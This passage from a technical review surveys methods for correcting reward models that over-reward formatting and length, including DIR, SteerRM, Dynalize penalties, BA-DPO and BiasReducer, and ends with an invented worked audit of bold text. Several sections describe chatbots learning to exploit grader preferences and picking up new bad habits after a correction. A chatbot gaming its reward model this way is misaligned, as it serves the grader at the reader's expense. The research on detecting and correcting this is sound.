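| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Biased pairs removed | 49.0% | 52.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues' correction | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% |

Deleting the biased pairs worked as well as any other method on this measure, but it lowered average accuracy across four parts of RewardBench from about 84% to 78%. DIR raised the average to about 89%, although accuracy on one of the four parts fell from 98.3% to 93.0%.

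Removing the whole preference makes sense here because it came from false labels, but a preference in ordinary data may be partly deserved. Suppose 90 out of 100 questions call for a list. A grader that always picks the suitable layout will choose the list 90 times, and reducing that to 50 would mean making it choose the wrong layout at least 40 times.

A preference that nobody planted may also be harder to remove. When Li, Cheng and colleagues applied DIR to length, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.533 to 0.468.

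Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, also aim to close the gap between formatted and plain versions, but without retraining the reward model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into features, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in both Markdown and plain text. The researchers ranked the features that were more active for the Markdown version by how large and consistent the difference was, and switched off the top ten whenever the reward model scored an answer.

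Most of the leading candidates were in the first few layers of the network, which mainly handle surface patterns. Switching off the ten features raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models. This is a real improvement, because the wrong answer in those pairs is presented more elaborately. But a reward model without these features may be worse at detecting whether a user who asked for a table got one, and the hard pairs don't test that.

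### Training against structure when people like it

Aiming to match people's choices is less drastic, since it leaves room for formatting that readers want. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged their correction by this standard. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature they were correcting for, such as list formatting, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. The winner stayed the same. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

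Each new pair is reasonable by itself, because the winning answer was already the better one. But the structured answer loses in every pair. Since the pairs don't reflect how often people prefer structure, they don't limit how strongly the reward model learns to penalize it.

The results depended on how the reward models' preferences compared with people's before the correction. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. The reward models had already chosen structured answers about as often as people did, so pushing them away from structure also moved them away from people's preferences. Disagreement about sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4% because the reward models had already favoured agreeable answers less than people did.

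The increase for structure is about 19 more disagreements in 400 verdicts, and those verdicts cover only 100 pairs of answers, so chance could account for some of it. We should still expect an increase, because a grader that already matches people has no excess preference for structure to remove.

Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed after any of these corrections. A developer who watched only a general benchmark would therefore have missed the over-correction.

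Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained a combined version on the three features where the method had helped, leaving out structure and sycophancy. The reward models' preference for longer answers fell to 45.2%, closing more than half the gap with people, and their preference for jargon fell to about 23%, closing nearly all of that gap. This is better than correcting every suspected bias, because it uses a comparison with people to decide which features need correcting.

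### What over-correction did to length

The clearest evidence of over-correction concerns length. Fein and colleagues gave reward models school mathematics questions with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171. They also had a language model expand the correct answer to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

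| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer | Wordy, after their fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

The first four models are recent, and their developers had curated the training data to avoid a preference for long answers. AllenAI's model now preferred the wrong answer 44% of the time when the correct one was wordy. DeBERTa, an older model, is biased towards length. Its 83.7% reflects that bias, since it performed at chance level when the answers were of similar length, and did so again once the researchers had removed the bias.

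Their fix works in both directions. They average the reward model's internal numbers for wordy answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and get a direction that represents wordiness. If h is the internal representation of an answer and p is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace h with

h − (p · h)p,

which removes whatever part of h lies along p. This lowered the scores of long answers in DeBERTa and tended to raise them in the models that had over-corrected.

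Fein and colleagues require that length make no difference to a reward model's score once correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone can't determine whether a right answer outscores a wrong one. This is a narrower requirement than neutrality about length in general.

When a grade measures correctness, the same standard applies to formatting. A right answer should beat a given wrong answer equally often, regardless of which answers have headings. A developer can test this by having the grader compare the two with headings on only the right answer, only the wrong one, both, and neither.

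The standard is too strict for a grade that measures usefulness, because it gives no credit for numbered steps that make a recipe easier to follow. It also gives no credit for a more helpful length, though a student may well be better off with 171 words than with 477. To measure usefulness, the standard would have to hold fixed both the answer's correctness and how much its layout helps the reader, and treat any remaining difference in score as excess. That is much harder to apply, because finding out whether a layout helped requires evidence from readers, whereas an answer key can establish correctness in mathematics.

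Even useful formatting shouldn't let a wrong answer beat a right one unless the error is too small to matter to the reader.

### Penalising what harms the reader

A developer could also leave the reward model alone and penalise harmful habits as they appear. Baldo and colleagues do this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the chatbot's recent answers along with their scores. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring answers and can add one new penalty to a running list. A second language model checks every training answer against the list, and the chatbot receives

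reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

A penalty comes off the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it any more.

Under the instructions, the model should report a flaw only if it definitely makes the answer worse for its reader. It should leave out "genuine quality, neutral style", and anything the reward model already marks down, and it may report nothing. It should therefore not report a helpful table or a harmless heading.

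In practice, the checking model sometimes penalised neutral style. Of its 20 penalties for counselling replies, one was for casual openings such as "Nice" and another was for putting dashes between nearly every clause. Like opening with "Okay", these habits are harmful mainly when repeated, but the model is given only one conversation at a time, so it has to penalise every instance.

The penalties mostly concern wording, length and content. None of the 35 penalty titles across counselling and creative writing mentions headings, bold or tables, although one penalises lists of over-specified instructions. Formatting may have decreased anyway. In one example, where a client says that irritation "kinda took over", the reply from the chatbot trained only on the reward model has several bold phrases and a bulleted list of things to try, while the chatbot trained with penalties asks in plain text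 what happened. One example isn't enough to tell how common this was.

Over 90% of the counselling replies from the chatbot trained without penalties had at least one of the listed flaws, and they averaged more than four each. Replies from the chatbot trained with penalties averaged fewer than two. That chatbot also did better on the counselling benchmark with each of the three models used as judge.

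Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 new pairs, each favoring an answer without the flaws over one with them, to the original set of roughly 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on held-out choices was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original. When they trained a chatbot with it, the benchmark score still rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new. A chatbot may therefore learn to exploit another flaw even after a developer has corrected the reward model's preference for lists.

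This approach takes more computation than a single correction. With 512 answers in each of 200 training steps, the second model has to check about 100,000 answers. The approach also responds to a bad habit only after it has appeared. The rule refers to harm to the reader, but no readers take part. If the language model that writes the penalties wrongly treats all bullets as formulaic, the chatbot will learn to avoid useful ones.

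### Why votes can't settle the target

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, let the developer name the feature to correct and choose how much of it should remain. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. Their version adds a bias term for the people who voted:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + θg)))

Here d is how much better A is than B, and g is 1 if only A has the named feature, −1 if only B has it and 0 otherwise. θ is how strongly the voter favours the feature for reasons other than quality. The formula has the same form as style control, but here it is used to train a chatbot, which learns from d while θ accounts for the voter's bias.

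They prove that votes can't show how much of a shared preference belongs in θ. Take the lists that won 65.5% of the time in the training data, which corresponds to a total of 0.64 in the exponent. If the answers are otherwise equal, each of these explanations fits the votes perfectly:

| What the list is worth | Voters' bias towards lists | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 65.5% |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 65.5% |
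| 0 | 0.64 | 65.5% |
| 1.00 | −0.36 | 65.5% |

Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because every row predicts the same votes. Votes can show that one person favours lists more than another does, provided their comparisons overlap, directly or through other voters, but not whether the first person likes lists too much or the second too little. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the developer has to make a normative choice, and that the people it affects should have a say.

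Reclassifying an amount c of the reward for a feature from bias to value multiplies the odds that the trained chatbot will use that feature by e^(c/β), where β controls how close the chatbot has to stay to its starting version. If β is 0.1, reclassifying just 0.1 of reward makes the odds about 2.7 times as high.

By default, the method keeps the feature as common as it was before this stage of training, so a chatbot that already formats too much will continue to do so. The developer can set a different rate, and can name a different feature for the next run. The feature can depend on the question as well as the answer, so a developer could in principle name "has a list where the question calls for prose", as long as a program could detect it.

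Ferrara and colleagues tested the correction on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 people. Ordinary DPO raised a small chatbot's use of Markdown only from 58.3% to 61.8%, which is within the noise, so they used a less direct measure: whether the chatbot's learned preferences predicted new votes better when the two answers differed in formatting than when they didn't. The difference was 6.6 percentage points with ordinary DPO and at most 0.4 with the correction. In a larger chatbot, the correction reduced it from 6.7 points to 3.3, but with so much uncertainty that the true improvement could be close to zero. These results suggest that the correction can stop a chatbot from learning the voters' taste for formatting, but they don't show that readers were better off.

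The same experiments show that correcting one feature can increase another. R-DPO, an earlier method, penalises length. At a reduced strength, it removed 77% to 89% of the length that ordinary DPO had added, but again over-corrected, leaving the chatbots favouring shorter answers. At the strength its developers had recommended, the small chatbot's answers fell to only 138 tokens, and the share with Markdown rose to 70%.

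*BiasReducer* automatically chooses which feature to correct. For each new set of answers, it ranks seven features, including formatting, emoji and length, by how strongly the reward model's scores depend on them and by how much a correction would change those scores. It then adjusts only the last step of the reward model, which turns internal numbers into a score. It limits each correction to keep the reward model's loss of accuracy on a separate set of known preferences within an allowed amount.

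When the method could correct several features at once, average accuracy rose by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on its own set of arena pairs. On the arena pairs, always preferring the shorter answer would do even better. Training chatbots on the corrected reward model gave more useful evidence. One small chatbot wrote 285 words on average instead of 331, and an independent LLM judge rated its answers slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. For another chatbot, quality stayed the same.

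The weakness of automatic selection is that scores can depend strongly on a feature without depending on it too much. In a set of recipes, scores may depend heavily on formatting because numbered steps help cooks. *BiasReducer* would still treat formatting as a candidate for correction, and only the cap on lost accuracy would limit that correction.

### An audit of one grader on two tasks

These methods change a grader's preference, but a developer first has to find out how much of it is excess. Suppose a developer has a reward model that favours bold and wants to use it for household instructions and for translations. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

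Correcting a grader requires stating what it should measure. For instructions, the target is the share of readers who complete the task without a mistake, and for translations it is faithfulness to the original, including its emphasis.

The developer builds matched pairs by collecting 100 plain answers for each task and making a second version of each with key phrases in bold. For instructions, the key phrases are quantities, temperatures and warnings. A program can add the bold without changing the words. The developer then makes a third version with a known fault, such as a missing step or a mistranslated sentence. The known fault puts the reward model's scores and the readers' results on a common scale.

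To measure the benefit of formatting, a different group of readers follows each version of the instructions. Readers succeed 70% of the time with the plain version, 80% with the bold version and 50% with the version that is missing a step. For the translations, bilingual reviewers deduct 10 marks for a mistranslated sentence and 2 for bold that isn't in the original.

Comparing the reward for bold with the penalty for an error shows whether bold is over-rewarded. In instructions, the reward model subtracts 1.0 for a missing step, which lowers readers' results by 20 percentage points. Bold raises them by 10 points, so it should add 0.5, but the reward model adds 0.8. In translations, the reward model subtracts 1.0 for a mistranslated sentence. Added bold is a fifth as serious, so it should subtract 0.2, but the reward model adds 0.4.

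| | Instructions | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Added for bold | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Deserved | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Excess | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The developer corrects only the excess reward, subtracting 0.3 for bold in instructions and 0.6 for bold that a translation adds. Subtracting 0.8 and 0.4 instead would make the reward model neutral to bold, but it would deny the instructions credit they had earned and leave the translations with no penalty for the added bold. Subtracting the average excess of 0.45 from both would penalize the instructions too much and the translations too little.

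Suppose a plain set of instructions is correct, and a version with bold contains a mistake that lowers its score by 0.6. The original reward model adds 0.8 for bold, so it scores the version with the mistake higher. The corrected model adds only 0.5, so it scores the correct version higher. The developer should test whether this result holds for many real mistakes, and with the bold on either answer.

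The developer should check for over-correction by testing the grader on new matched pairs. Bold should now add about 0.5 to the scores for instructions and take about 0.2 off the scores for translations. If the figure for instructions is close to zero, the correction has gone too far. The new pairs should include translations of texts that had bold in the original, where keeping it is right. The developer should also check length, headings and lists, because the chatbot may use more of them once bold adds less to its scores.

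Measuring the benefit takes most of the effort. With 290 readers for each version, the 10-point gain from bold has a margin of error of about 7 points. The justified reward for bold could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85, so the developer couldn't be sure that 0.8 was too much. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,600 readers for each version, or 4,800 for all three. If each reader spends five minutes on the task, that is 400 hours of reading for one kind of formatting in one kind of answer.

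The calculation also assumes that the reward model's penalty for a missing step is right. If that penalty is too small, the calculation will undervalue bold. The measured benefit is an average, and it comes from bolding the phrases that matter most. A chatbot trained on the corrected scores can still earn 0.5 by bolding the wrong phrases, so the developer has to repeat the audit on the chatbot's new answers.

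Some requests belong to both tasks, such as a request to translate a recipe, and the developer has to decide which correction applies. Other requests, such as one for a condolence letter, give readers no task that can be timed or scored. The developer can only ask people how they would feel if they received a condolence letter with bold text, and then decide how much weight to give their answers.
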